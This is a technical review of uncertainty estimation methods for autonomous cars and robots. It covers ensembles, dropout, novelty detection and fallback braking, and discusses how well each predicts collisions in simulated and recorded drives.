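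The fallback action also made late warnings less dangerous than they would be on a real road. It allowed braking at up to 10 m/s², about the limit of tyre grip on dry asphalt, so the vehicle could stop from 10 m/s in 5 metres. At 5 m/s², a more realistic rate on a wet road, it would need 10 metres.

The study of Ensemble Quantile Networks gives exact figures for ordinary traffic. Each of the ten networks predicts a distribution of possible rewards. The spread of the distribution measures irreducible uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks measures model uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues tested a 12-metre truck at a busy intersection with a partly blocked view, using 1,000 test drives for each of five training runs. The truck switches to its backup plan when the standard deviation exceeds the limit shown in the table.

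| System | Collisions | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 |
| Irreducible uncertainty up to 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 |
| Irreducible uncertainty up to 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 |
| Irreducible up to 1.5, model uncertainty up to 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 |

The limit on model uncertainty removed the last 0.3 per cent of collisions and added less than two seconds to the crossing time. Tightening the other limit to remove them added almost 24 seconds. The system achieved most of its improvement over the single network without any limits, so much of its benefit comes from better driving in general.

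The next test raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, to keep irreducible uncertainty out of the test. Without a limit on model uncertainty, collisions increased significantly as the traffic got faster. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more drives ended in a timeout because the truck never crossed. In one example, the truck without the limit drove into the path of a car travelling at 23 m/s, while the truck with the limit waited.

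This experiment also shows how a badly designed ensemble could pass tests run only in familiar traffic. In those conditions, the number of networks and the scale of the random parts made little difference. The truck collided in 3.0, 1.5 and 1.9 per cent of drives with ensembles of 3, 10 and 30 networks, respectively. But with too few networks or too small a scale, it often failed to detect that the traffic had become too fast.

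There is no obvious way to choose the scale in advance. Hoel and colleagues recommend adjusting it to the size of the rewards, but they used scales of 50, 1 and 300, found by informal search, in three studies where the highest possible values were about 100, 1 and 10.

Both intersection studies changed a quantity that the networks receive directly. A car at 23 m/s produces unusual readings from the start, whereas the pedestrians who did not give way in the simulations of Lütjens and colleagues produced readings that looked normal. The good results with fast cars therefore don't show that an ensemble would detect a driver who approaches at a familiar speed and then does something unexpected.

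### Penalising uncertainty during training

A designer can also use uncertainty when training a driving policy, so that the finished car needs no threshold. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) took this approach in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, using recordings of a busy American highway. They first trained a network to predict how a traffic scene changes after each action, using 80 per cent of 5,596 recorded car journeys. They then trained the driving policy entirely on this network's predictions, so unlike in standard reinforcement learning, the car never tried out actions in traffic or a simulator while learning.

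Such a policy can exploit mistakes in the predictor. If the predictor wrongly predicts that swerving across three lanes leads to an empty road, the policy learns to swerve, with no real driving to correct the mistake. The recordings contain ordinary human driving, so they provide little data on what happens after unusual actions.

Henaff and colleagues therefore minimised

C + λ·U

where C is a cost for driving too close to other cars or over lane markings, λ is the uncertainty weight and U is the model uncertainty. To obtain U, they applied Monte Carlo dropout to the predictor and added up the variances of its outputs. The sum covers several future steps, so the policy also learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar scenes later on.

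The group tested the policies in recorded traffic held out from training. One car followed the policy and all the others repeated their original journeys. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road section without colliding or leaving the road.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted driving cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Model uncertainty U | 1,081.2 | 0.4 |
| Average distance (m) | 14.9 | 168.8 |
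| Successful drives | 0.0% | 73.5% |

The policy without the penalty had less than half the predicted cost of the policy with it, but it failed every drive in the test. It did worse than a car that simply kept its speed and direction, which succeeded in 16.2 per cent of drives.

Much of the benefit may come from staying close to human driving, whether or not the method measures uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues also tested a version that replaced both penalties with the distance from the recorded human path. With the same type of predictor, this version succeeded in 63.7 per cent of drives and the uncertainty penalty in 69.1 per cent. However, the distance version failed almost completely when the predictor could generate several possible futures, while the uncertainty penalty worked well with both types of predictor.

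The finished policy is a single network that doesn't calculate uncertainty while driving. It has learned to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar scenes, but if another driver creates such a scene, it has no signal to drive more cautiously. It also fails more than a quarter of the time, while none of the human drivers in the recordings collided.

### Uncertainty in the seconds before a crash

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, measured whether uncertainty rises before a crash. Their system learned by imitation, without rewards. A network predicted from a camera image which of 200 ranges of steering angle a driver would choose.

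They ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout and calculated the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible angles. Mutual information therefore measures how much the predictions differ between runs and excludes uncertainty common to all of them. If half the runs assign all their probability to going left and the other half to going right, the average prediction is an even split with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If every run predicts an even split, the average prediction and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero.

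The simulated car drove at about 15 miles per hour until it crashed. Mutual information predicted crashes best three seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.501, it flagged 73 per cent of the moments three seconds before a crash and 28 per cent of the moments that did not lead to one. It may have flagged some of the other crashes earlier or later. The group chose the threshold on the same data, so both rates look somewhat better than they would in new drives.

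The false alarms would be a serious problem on a road. Suppose 1 per cent of all moments fall three seconds before a crash. Out of 1,000 moments, the system would correctly flag about 7 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 277 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings would precede a crash, and that share would be lower for a safer driver.

Three seconds was plenty of time in this test because the car was slow enough to cover only about 20 metres. At 25 m/s, it would cover 75 metres, slightly less than the distance Hoel and colleagues' truck needs to stop. Michelmore and colleagues planned to test higher speeds, at which the uncertainty might also rise earlier or later.

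In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained with dropout on a simulated roundabout. The network kept the car in its lane every time in clear weather at noon, the only condition in its training data. Its safety rate was 0.87 over all weather conditions except rain, and 0.58 when rain was included. A network using another uncertainty method, variational inference, reached 0.91 over all conditions. Variational inference learns a mean and a variance for each weight and draws the weights from those distributions. The roundabout drives used no warnings, so the results compare the two networks' steering, not the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

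A much larger test also links dropout uncertainty to failures, in simulated cars that learned by driving among copies of themselves. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorts about 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by uncertainty. Failures, which include collisions, leaving the road and not finishing, rose steadily from 1.01 per cent of drives in the group with the lowest uncertainty to 14.96 per cent in the group with the highest.

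The drives took place on maps that were not used in training, so the link between uncertainty and failure does not depend on memorised roads. A simple formula fitted to other maps converted the uncertainty into failure probabilities that were wrong by only 1.4 percentage points on average. But about 85 per cent of the drives in the most uncertain group still went well, so the estimate is more useful for finding difficult situations to add to the training data, where a false alarm does little harm, than for deciding when to brake.

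*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* examines the 100 moments of highest uncertainty in one simulated evaluation. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. Seven involved a collision and nine more involved unsafe driving, such as cutting off other traffic. Visual inspection revealed no clear reason for the uncertainty in the 17 moments without an interaction.

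### Braking as the cause of a collision

False alarms matter more if the response to them is dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 35 m/s is following a truck travelling at 25 m/s, and the car's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the truck keeps its speed, the driver needs a gap of about 16 metres to avoid a collision. If the truck brakes gently at 1 m/s², the gap must be 19 metres. If it brakes hard at 4 m/s², the gap must be 37 metres, or more than 50 if the driver takes half a second longer to react.

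None of Hoel and colleagues' experiments properly tests the danger that hard braking causes a rear-end collision. In both intersection studies, the other cars come from the side roads and none follows the trained vehicle. On the highway, there are cars behind the truck, but a standard driver model keeps adjusting their speed to the vehicle in front. During training, the truck loses 10 points whenever it forces another vehicle to brake harder than 4.5 m/s². This penalty can teach the truck not to choose such actions, but the fallback action overrides what it has learned. Hoel and colleagues do not report how often hard braking led to a rear-end collision or a near miss.

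The strongest result in favour of braking has a similar gap. Michelmore and colleagues placed a simulated car 40 metres from an obstacle and had the variational inference network steer it. The car slowed down when fewer than 70 per cent of the sampled networks agreed closely with the chosen steering angle, or when mutual information was high. When fewer than 60 per cent agreed, it stopped and asked a person to take over. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the share of safe drives from 0 to 90 per cent (± 5 percentage points). In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and never stopped to ask for help.

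The group set these thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car drove towards the obstacle without any warnings. This is a sensible way to calibrate them, but it shows little about how they would work with a different obstacle. The group describes no traffic behind the car, so stopping carried no risk.

Braking is much riskier in Henaff and colleagues' recorded traffic because the other cars cannot react. A car that brakes when its human counterpart did not may be hit from behind, which counts as a failed drive. The policy with the uncertainty penalty learned to brake and accelerate around other cars and still completed almost three quarters of its drives. This suggests that caution learned in training need not lead to reckless braking. The result does not show whether the same is true of an emergency stop triggered by a threshold, and the group did not separate rear-end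 collisions from other failures.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) compares a car with and without a fallback triggered by uncertainty. The planner scores 8,192 possible paths and normally takes the one with the highest score. It learned these scores from a rule-based expert rather than by trial and error. Uncertainty is calculated from how a single network distributes its scores. When uncertainty is too high, the car replaces the highest-scoring path with the most similar of 20 paths that are safe on average.

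Across four versions of the uncertainty measure, the score for avoiding collisions that were the car's fault rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7 out of 100. The score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2. The small gain in safety came from the car hardly moving. Because the collision score covers only collisions that were the car's fault, it may leave out crashes where another driver hits the car after it slows down for no visible reason.

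Sima and colleagues propose adjusting the network while it drives. They group the paths into five directions and make small changes to the weights that concentrate the scores on fewer directions. A version using a similar measure without grouping the paths raised the collision score to 99.3 and left progress almost unchanged at 85.7. The adjustment helps when one dangerous path has a high score by accident while most similar paths have low scores. If the network wrongly gives a whole direction high scores, the adjustment could concentrate the scores further on that direction.

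Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, also object that braking whenever uncertainty crosses a threshold can hold up traffic. They keep an ensemble with randomized prior functions but add a filter that corrects its actions as little as possible. The filter uses the quantity

h = d² − r²

where d is the distance to another vehicle and r is the smallest distance allowed. In its simplest form, it requires h to keep at least a share 1 − λ of its value from one step to the next. With d = 20 metres, r = 4 metres and λ = 0.1, the vehicle may come at most 1 metre closer in one step. Halving λ halves that distance.

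The filter becomes stricter as uncertainty rises, so the vehicle can approach more slowly or steer differently before it needs to stop. Yu and colleagues report that this improved safety in simulated intersections while maintaining traffic flow. The basic limit relies on measured distances, so it should still provide some protection when all the networks output the same wrong value. If a car approaches from behind, a rule that only limits how fast the gap may close can require the vehicle to accelerate, which may be impossible when the road ahead is blocked.

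## Recorded drives: how many collisions the estimate caught

McAllister and colleagues trained collision predictors for a small indoor car on recordings from one place, ran them on recordings from another, and counted how many impending crashes each would have prevented. Few of the road and pedestrian tests counted the crashes that a warning rule missed in a place the vehicle had never visited.

### A replay instead of a drive

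The predictors ran on recorded motions and never controlled the car. Each motion consists of a colour image of 64 by 36 pixels, the 16 steering commands that followed it, and a record of any collision during those steps. In the replay, the car requests help when a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls below two seconds, and the group assumes that help always prevents the crash. Every method is tested on the same motions, so none can score better because of an easier stretch of corridor.

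The comparison included a bootstrapped ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a single network and a form of variational inference. The dropout version adjusted its own dropout rate during training, so a badly chosen rate is not an obvious explanation for its results. The group also tested a novelty detector, an approach that Richter and Roy had earlier proposed for robot navigation. This detector is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. It scores how unlikely each image is under the training distribution, and the car asks for help when the score is high, regardless of the collision risk.

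A car that constantly asks for help never crashes, so the group compared the methods at equal levels of autonomy, meaning the share of time the car drives without help. As a baseline, a car that asked for help at random moments would avert roughly 10 per cent of crashes at 90 per cent autonomy and roughly half at 50 per cent.

### New textures and traffic cones

McAllister and colleagues first recorded 30,000 motions in each of several environments, using a simulated car that drove at a fixed speed and steered at random. One test used training data from three environments and took place in a fourth, which had the same layout but different wall and floor textures. Textures don't affect whether the car will hit a wall, so a good warning rule should ignore them. The novelty detector did much worse than every other method.

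In another test, the group added traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, to a set of mostly familiar objects. This time a good rule should react to the change. The group published the results as curves and illustrated them with one drive, in which their proposed method's uncertainty was low in the familiar scene and high when a cone was in view. The curves cover all crashes in the environment with cones, so they do not show how many crashes into cones each method missed.

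### A second building

For the real test, the car's training data came from one building (53,018 motions) and its test data from another (29,138 motions). The buildings differed in hallway width and the look of their floors, walls and ceilings. Some floors were carpeted and others reflective.

| Method | Averted at 50% autonomy | Averted at 70% | Averted at 90% | Missed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
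| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Dropout | 82.0% | 74.9% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Single network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 92.4% |

When the car could ask for help a tenth of the time, the ensemble missed about a third of the crashes and the single network missed half. When the car could ask for help half of the time, the ensemble still missed one crash in ten.

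In the training building, at 90 per cent autonomy, the ensemble missed 7.5 per cent of crashes and the single network 11.3 per cent. These figures come from the training data, so they overstate how well both methods predict crashes. In a new building, the ensemble's miss rate was 4.6 times as high and the single network's 4.4 times. The ensemble's relative advantage did not grow. It missed 34 per cent fewer crashes than the single network in the training building and 29 per cent fewer in the new one.

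That is a little surprising if disagreement mainly signals unfamiliar places. Much of the ensemble's lead may come from its average prediction, which is usually steadier than a single network's. McAllister and colleagues could have separated the effect of averaging from that of disagreement by applying the single network's rule, a fixed margin in seconds, to the ensemble's average, but their table doesn't include this version.

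Dropout did worse than the single network at 50 per cent autonomy, missing 18.0 per cent of crashes against 14.7. The rule for asking for help suggests why. The car asks for help when μ − βσ < 2, where β is the uncertainty weight. This is the same as

(μ − 2)/σ < β

The left side is the number of spreads between the predicted time and the two-second limit. At 50 per cent autonomy, β must be close to the median of this ratio over all motions. Dropout missed nearly one crash in five, and the ratio before those crashes was therefore higher than in about half of all motions, which means the prediction indicated less danger than it did in typical driving. The same was true of about one crash in ten for the ensemble.

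The spread was either too small before these crashes or too large in harmless moments, which then used up the requests for help. Dropout missed 4.7 per cent of crashes at 50 per cent autonomy even in the training building, where the single network missed none, so the new building is not the only cause.

The replay doesn't show how a robot that chose its own movements would perform. A planner tends to pick movements whose risk the networks underestimate, so the networks could miss a larger share of collisions than they did in the recorded drives. But a competent planner heads for walls less often than a car that steers at random, so it might crash less often overall.

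The test also treats a request for help as the only possible response. If the cautious estimate is 2.1 seconds and a crash follows, the replay counts a miss, although Kahn and colleagues' formula might already have slowed the robot enough to make the collision harmless. The missed shares therefore apply to a threshold and are only weak evidence about gradual slowing. They also come from a single pair of buildings, and the table has no margins of error. If the test data contained 3,000 crashes, for example, the percentages would have standard errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points from chance alone.

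### Novelty without danger

Requests based on the novelty score averted fewer crashes than random requests would have. At 50 per cent autonomy, they averted 23.6 per cent of crashes, less than half the share expected by chance. The score must therefore have generally been lower before crashes than in ordinary driving.

The score averted only 18.3 per cent of crashes in the training building at the same level of autonomy, so the unfamiliar building did not cause this reversal. The reversal may occur because a wall fills most of the image shortly before a crash, and a plain surface is easy to redraw. A long corridor with doors, furniture and reflections is harder to redraw, even when the car has plenty of room.

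The score was also not much good for recognising the new building. McAllister and colleagues found considerable overlap between the scores of images from the two buildings.

Another method combined the novelty score with the single network's predicted time to collision. In the training building, the combination averted as many crashes as the single network at 80 and 90 per cent autonomy. In the new building, it averted 35.5 per cent of crashes at 80 per cent autonomy, compared with 64.9 per cent for the single network alone. At 90 per cent autonomy, the combination averted only 7.6 per cent. Settings that did no harm in the training building probably triggered requests in harmless parts of the new one, leaving few for the moments before a crash.

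### Redrawing the unfamiliar image

McAllister and colleagues propose using the autoencoder to translate unfamiliar images into familiar ones. Their method works as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the new image into 32 numbers, each with a mean and a variance.
2. The computer draws several random sets of 32 numbers from these distributions, and the decoder turns each set into an image that resembles the training images.
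3. The collision predictor runs on every redrawn image with the same planned steering.
4. The car uses the mean and standard deviation of all the resulting predictions to decide whether to ask for help.

If the ceiling is black instead of white, the redrawn images may differ in colour, but the predicted time to collision should stay the same. An unfamiliar obstacle should produce redrawn images that differ in ways that change the prediction.

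In an invented example, a car is one second from hitting a pale crate. All the networks in an ensemble miss the crate and predict 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 1, the cautious estimate is 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 seconds, so the car drives on. Now suppose that six of ten redrawn images contain a familiar dark box, for which the networks predict 1 second, and the other four show an empty corridor, for which they predict 6. The mean falls to 3 seconds. The variance between the redrawn images is 0.6 × (1 − 3)² + 0.4 × (6 − 3)² = 6. Adding the variance between the networks, 0.04, gives a standard deviation of 2.46. The cautious estimate falls to 0.54 seconds, and the car requests help.

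The method fails if the decoder erases the crate from all ten redrawn images, leaving an empty corridor. McAllister and colleagues assume that both buildings share underlying features, such as the positions of obstacles, and that an encoder trained in one can recognise them in the other. They acknowledge that the encoder may be unreliable on unfamiliar images, and they offer no guarantee.

| Crashes averted | 50% autonomy, original image | 50%, redrawn | 90% autonomy, original image | 90%, redrawn |
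|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6% | 91.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Dropout | 82.0% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Variational inference | 83.2% | 89.1% | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| Single network | 85.3% | 87.5% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

Redrawing helped dropout and variational inference considerably when the car could request help half of the time. At 90 per cent autonomy it made almost no difference, and the ensemble did slightly worse with it. With the simulated cones, by contrast, the improvement was clearest at high levels of autonomy.

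Redrawing can also discard useful detail. In the training building, where it should be unnecessary, it lowered the share of collisions the single network averted at 80 per cent autonomy from 96.0 to 91.9 per cent. McAllister and colleagues call the overall improvement substantial, which seems overstated for the ensemble, their best predictor.

### Networks that extrapolate alike

A very small model shows how several networks can agree about an obstacle that none of them has learned to recognise. Suppose that each network computes the raw collision score

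f = a·x + b·g + c

where x measures how dark the area ahead is, g measures a pattern of reflections typical of glass, and a, b and c are learned weights. The training building has no glass, so g is always zero there.

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. For one example with predicted probability p and label y, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to b is (p − y)·g, which is zero whenever g is zero. The recordings therefore have no influence on b. Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the data counteract it, so b shrinks to zero in all the networks. When the robot meets a glass door, the reflections don't affect the networks' scores, which are nearly the same as for an empty corridor.

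Without weight decay, each network keeps its random initial value of b. The networks' predictions about the glass door then differ, but only by as much as their starting weights did. Resampling the recordings changes nothing, with or without weight decay, because g is zero in every resample.

Large networks learn their own features from the image, and different networks tend to learn similar ones. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) describes networks that receive a handwritten digit and a photograph together, either of which is enough to predict the answer. The networks rely on the digit, which is simpler, and ignore the photograph. Changing the random seed, the architecture or the training settings does not change this. If dark patches were the easiest sign of an obstacle in the training building, every network in an ensemble could learn to look for them and miss a pale crate.

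*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement among networks trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, was a poor detector of images from three other datasets. The test covered novelty rather than danger, but a robot that relies on disagreement to notice an unfamiliar obstacle needs to detect both. Small demonstrations can make disagreement look more reliable. The paper notes that researchers usually illustrate disagreement outside the training distribution with toy data that have only a few dimensions. Lütjens and colleagues' test with obstacles on the untrained side, for example, had two inputs.

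*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how, if a machine has never received any reward, all the networks in a bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the machine has never visited. A collision predictor trained only on careful human driving would have the same problem. Every label would be "no collision", so every resample would contain only that label, and the networks could fit the data by predicting no risk anywhere.

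The fixed random networks that Hoel and colleagues added to their ensembles are one remedy. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes another, which trains the networks to make the same predictions on the training data and different predictions on data from outside it. Unlike ordinary resampling, this encourages the networks to learn different features. But a designer would need images from outside the recorded drives and would have to guess which kinds of unfamiliar place matter.

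### The dispute over dropout

The DeepMind researcher Ian Osband and his co-authors report another weakness of dropout in an appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. They fitted networks to twenty noisy points on a wavy curve, with no points between 0.6 and 0.8 on the horizontal axis. At 0.75, dropout's average prediction lay far outside the range of the data.

They think this happens because dropout only makes local changes to one fitted network. Bootstrapping trains each network separately, so the networks can fit the data quite differently. If a single collision predictor fails to detect glass doors, switching off some of its units is unlikely to produce a version that detects them.

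Osband and his colleagues also object to how dropout behaves where outcomes vary. If nearly identical inputs have very different recorded values, a network trained to minimise squared error converges on their mean, and the dropout samples stay close to it. Bootstrapped networks are each trained on a different selection of the values, so their predictions vary more. The objection is weaker for collision labels. When half of a group of similar movements end in a crash, the right probability is 0.5, and with enough recordings the networks should all predict it.

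In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and two colleagues prove that copying a dataset does not change the spread from dropout with a fixed rate. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the weights. If two windows have losses of 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, and a thousand copies of each have the same average. The same weights therefore remain optimal, and the spread does not change. A robot with this form of dropout gets the same spread from one pass by a pillar as from a thousand identical passes.

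They admit that the case is somewhat contrived. It also doesn't directly explain a missed collision, because the spread is too large in familiar places rather than too small in new ones. But it could still lead to one indirectly. If a robot often asks for help beside familiar pillars, its designer may lower the uncertainty weight, which also weakens the warning in front of a glass door.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem and propose letting the network learn the rate during training. Their loss has the form

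average loss on the data + K/N

where N is the number of training examples and K measures how far the network departs from the designer's initial assumptions. K includes a term that pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5. As N grows, this term counts for less and the rate can fall.

On data from a straight line with added noise, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the model uncertainty fell as well. In a reinforcement learning task, a machine had to balance a pendulum on a cart. The rates dropped as it gathered experience, and it matched the reward of an earlier system with a fixed rate.

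Osband and his colleagues reply that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference. McAllister and colleagues' results also give a practical reason for doubt. They tested dropout with a learned rate, and the bootstrapped ensemble beat it at every level of autonomy in the new building. The learned rate is the same for every image, so it can suit the training building on average without increasing the spread of predictions for an image of a glass door.

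*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) partly defends dropout by interpreting it as an implicit form of bootstrapping. Switching off units removes some of what the network has learned, much as resampling removes some of the data. The paper suggests that this explains why dropout estimates are often well calibrated, but notes that switching off units after training does not fully reproduce the effect of training on different data. This limitation matters for missed collisions because a network trained without some of the recordings may learn a different way to recognise obstacles, which switching off units in a trained network cannot produce.

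### Inputs of a new kind

McAllister and colleagues argue that better approximations to Bayesian inference would not be enough. A network trained in cities may have well-determined weights for city streets and still give senseless predictions on country roads, and more recordings from cities would not help.

There is a reasonable objection to this argument. An exact Bayesian method should be uncertain about any weight that the data do not determine, and the small model with the glass door makes it possible to check. Treat f as a quantity that the robot measures with noise, so that the standard formula for a linear model applies. Before training, let b have a mean of zero and a variance of λ, independent of the other weights. Because g is zero in all the recordings, the variance of b after training is still λ, however many recordings there are. For a glass door with g = 2, the reflections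 therefore contribute a standard deviation of

2·√λ

to the score. The uncertainty does not vanish, so the objection is correct as far as it goes. But the designer chose λ before seeing any data. Take a mean score of −3 and Kahn and colleagues' formula with an uncertainty weight of 2, and ignore the small uncertainty about the other weights. With λ = 0.01, the spread is 0.2 and the risk estimate is 0.07, so the robot barely slows down. With λ = 4, the spread is 4 and the estimate is 0.99, so it slows to a creep. Both are exact results, and the recordings give no reason to prefer one to the other.

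A designer can choose a large λ to be safe, but then a harmless new texture on the walls can have the same effect as a glass door. The recordings do not show which of the two is dangerous. Fixed random networks have the same problem, which may be why Hoel and colleagues had to set the networks' scale by trial and error.

### Ranking dangerous moments above harmless ones

A warning signal is useful if it is higher before collisions than at other times, even if it is not an accurate probability. Researchers often measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a random one.

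Some tests are encouraging. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) examined more than 250 failures of simulated cars that steered by camera. The failures came from conditions such as snow and darkness, or from faults deliberately introduced into the networks. Both dropout and ensembles warned of most failures several seconds ahead. They found 6 to 15 per cent more failures than two rival methods, one of which used an autoencoder to measure novelty. The ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms.

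The failures in this test were departures from the road, not collisions with obstacles. The networks predicted steering angles, so they disagreed about the steering itself, which is what could go wrong. Snow or darkness also changes the whole image, while a crate or a glass door may change only a small part of it. Grewal and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that disagreement can predict bad steering in strange conditions, but weaker evidence that it can reveal an unfamiliar obstacle. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, the link between dropout uncertainty and failure held on new maps, but these came from the same dataset as the training maps.

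Measures based on one network's own outputs have done much worse. Sima and colleagues set thresholds on the uncertainty of driving planners to identify their failures. In one version, the threshold caught 47.2 per cent of failures but classified only 34.9 per cent of all scenes correctly. Whatever the share of failures, it must therefore have flagged at least 65 per cent of successful scenes, a higher rate than for failures. With a different planner and measure, the threshold caught 41.3 per cent of failures and flagged no more than 32 per cent of successful scenes, which is better than chance but still missed most failures.

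*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated robots that follow written directions. Signals from the robots' own outputs predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.301 to 0.673. Several were below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank collisions as less risky than safe moves, as the novelty score did in McAllister and colleagues' tests. Distances from a depth sensor did better, at 0.759 to 0.832. A robot's recent movements reached 0.862 to 0.981, mainly because a robot that has just failed to move forward will usually fail again, but this history can't be used to predict the first contact.

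The most direct recent comparison, which involves ensembles, is *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025). They tested whether various signals could identify planned paths that would lead to a collision, using recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, and four driving planners that turn sensor readings directly into a path. Their own signal comes from a small additional network trained on examples of colliding and safe plans. The network takes in the planner's internal data and the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path.

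This trained monitor had a significantly higher AUROC than dropout, ensembles and the other baselines on all four planners. The result supports a point the group takes from earlier work, that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. The monitor learns to recognise danger from labelled collisions, whereas disagreement between networks measures it only indirectly. Yet when the monitor's threshold was set to catch half of all collisions, only 46.5 to 63.1 per cent of its warnings were correct, which means roughly 30 to 60 false alarms for every 50 collisions caught.

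The monitor is also an ordinary network trained on past drives, so it could be wrong about a new kind of obstacle. The recorded test sequences were new to it, but they came from the same dataset as its training examples.

Xiong and colleagues then let the monitor stop a simulated car, which they could not test by replaying the small indoor car's drives. The simulated car faced staged dangers from stationary vehicles and vehicles approaching from the front or side. Braking to a standstill when the estimated risk was high reduced one planner's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. About half of the moments in these scenarios led to a collision, far more than on an ordinary road, so the test gives little idea of how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

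## Robots operating in unfamiliar buildings, forests and terrain

A robot exploring a building alone cannot ask a person for help when its collision predictor becomes unreliable, so Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave their robot a cautious fallback policy. The robot normally relies on a deep network that predicts collisions from camera images. A separate novelty detector checks whether each image resembles the training data. If it does not, the robot switches to the fallback policy, which does not depend on the network.

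Richter and Roy chose a novelty detector because they doubted that ensembles, bootstrapping or dropout could efficiently produce accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data.

### Judging an image by its reconstruction

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) describes the robot as a model race car that learned to drive through a hallway. Its novelty detector is an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct the training images. The novelty score of a new image is the mean squared error of its reconstruction,

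e = (1/n)·Σ(x_i − r_i)²

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i, r_i is its reconstructed brightness and n is the number of pixels.

Because the score averages squared error over the whole image, a large harmless change can raise it more than a small dangerous one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the reconstruction of a familiar hallway is off by 0.05 at every pixel, the score is 0.0025. A new ceiling colour that puts a tenth of the pixels off by 0.5 raises the score to about eleven times that value, while a small crate that puts one pixel in a hundred off by 0.5 only about doubles it.

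In a related objection, the 2019 paper argues that an autoencoder working on raw images will fail on complex real scenes, where details such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs should not affect the steering. It proposes basing the novelty score on the parts of the image that affect the driving network's output.

### The cautious policy and its cost in speed

The cautious policy is slower because it cannot gamble on what lies out of sight. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy explain that a planner can guarantee safety only if it knows that its path will remain free of collisions after the planned movement ends. Designers often meet this condition by making sure that an emergency stop is always possible. If the robot can see free space for a distance d and can brake at a rate a, its speed must then satisfy

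v ≤ √(2ad)

A robot that sees 2 metres of free space and brakes at 4 m/s² can drive at up to 4 m/s and still stop within that space. Driving 50 per cent faster would require 4.5 metres, or 2.25 times the distance. A learned collision predictor lets the robot exceed this limit where similar places in the training data turned out to be free of obstacles.

Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), includes another predictor, which uses Bayesian inference to return to safe behaviour as situations become less familiar. A simple estimate with this property is

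p = (c + w·p₀)/(n + w)

where n is the number of similar situations on record, c is the number of those that ended in a collision, p₀ is a cautious initial assumption and w is the weight of that assumption. With p₀ = 0.5 and w = 10, the estimated risk is 0.5 when there are no similar recordings and 0.05 after 90 without a collision. Navigation with the thesis's Bayesian predictor was collision-free at up to twice the speed of conventional planners.

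Counting similar situations is harder with raw camera images because two images of the same danger may have few pixels in common. This may be why Richter and Roy used a separate detector with their image-based network.

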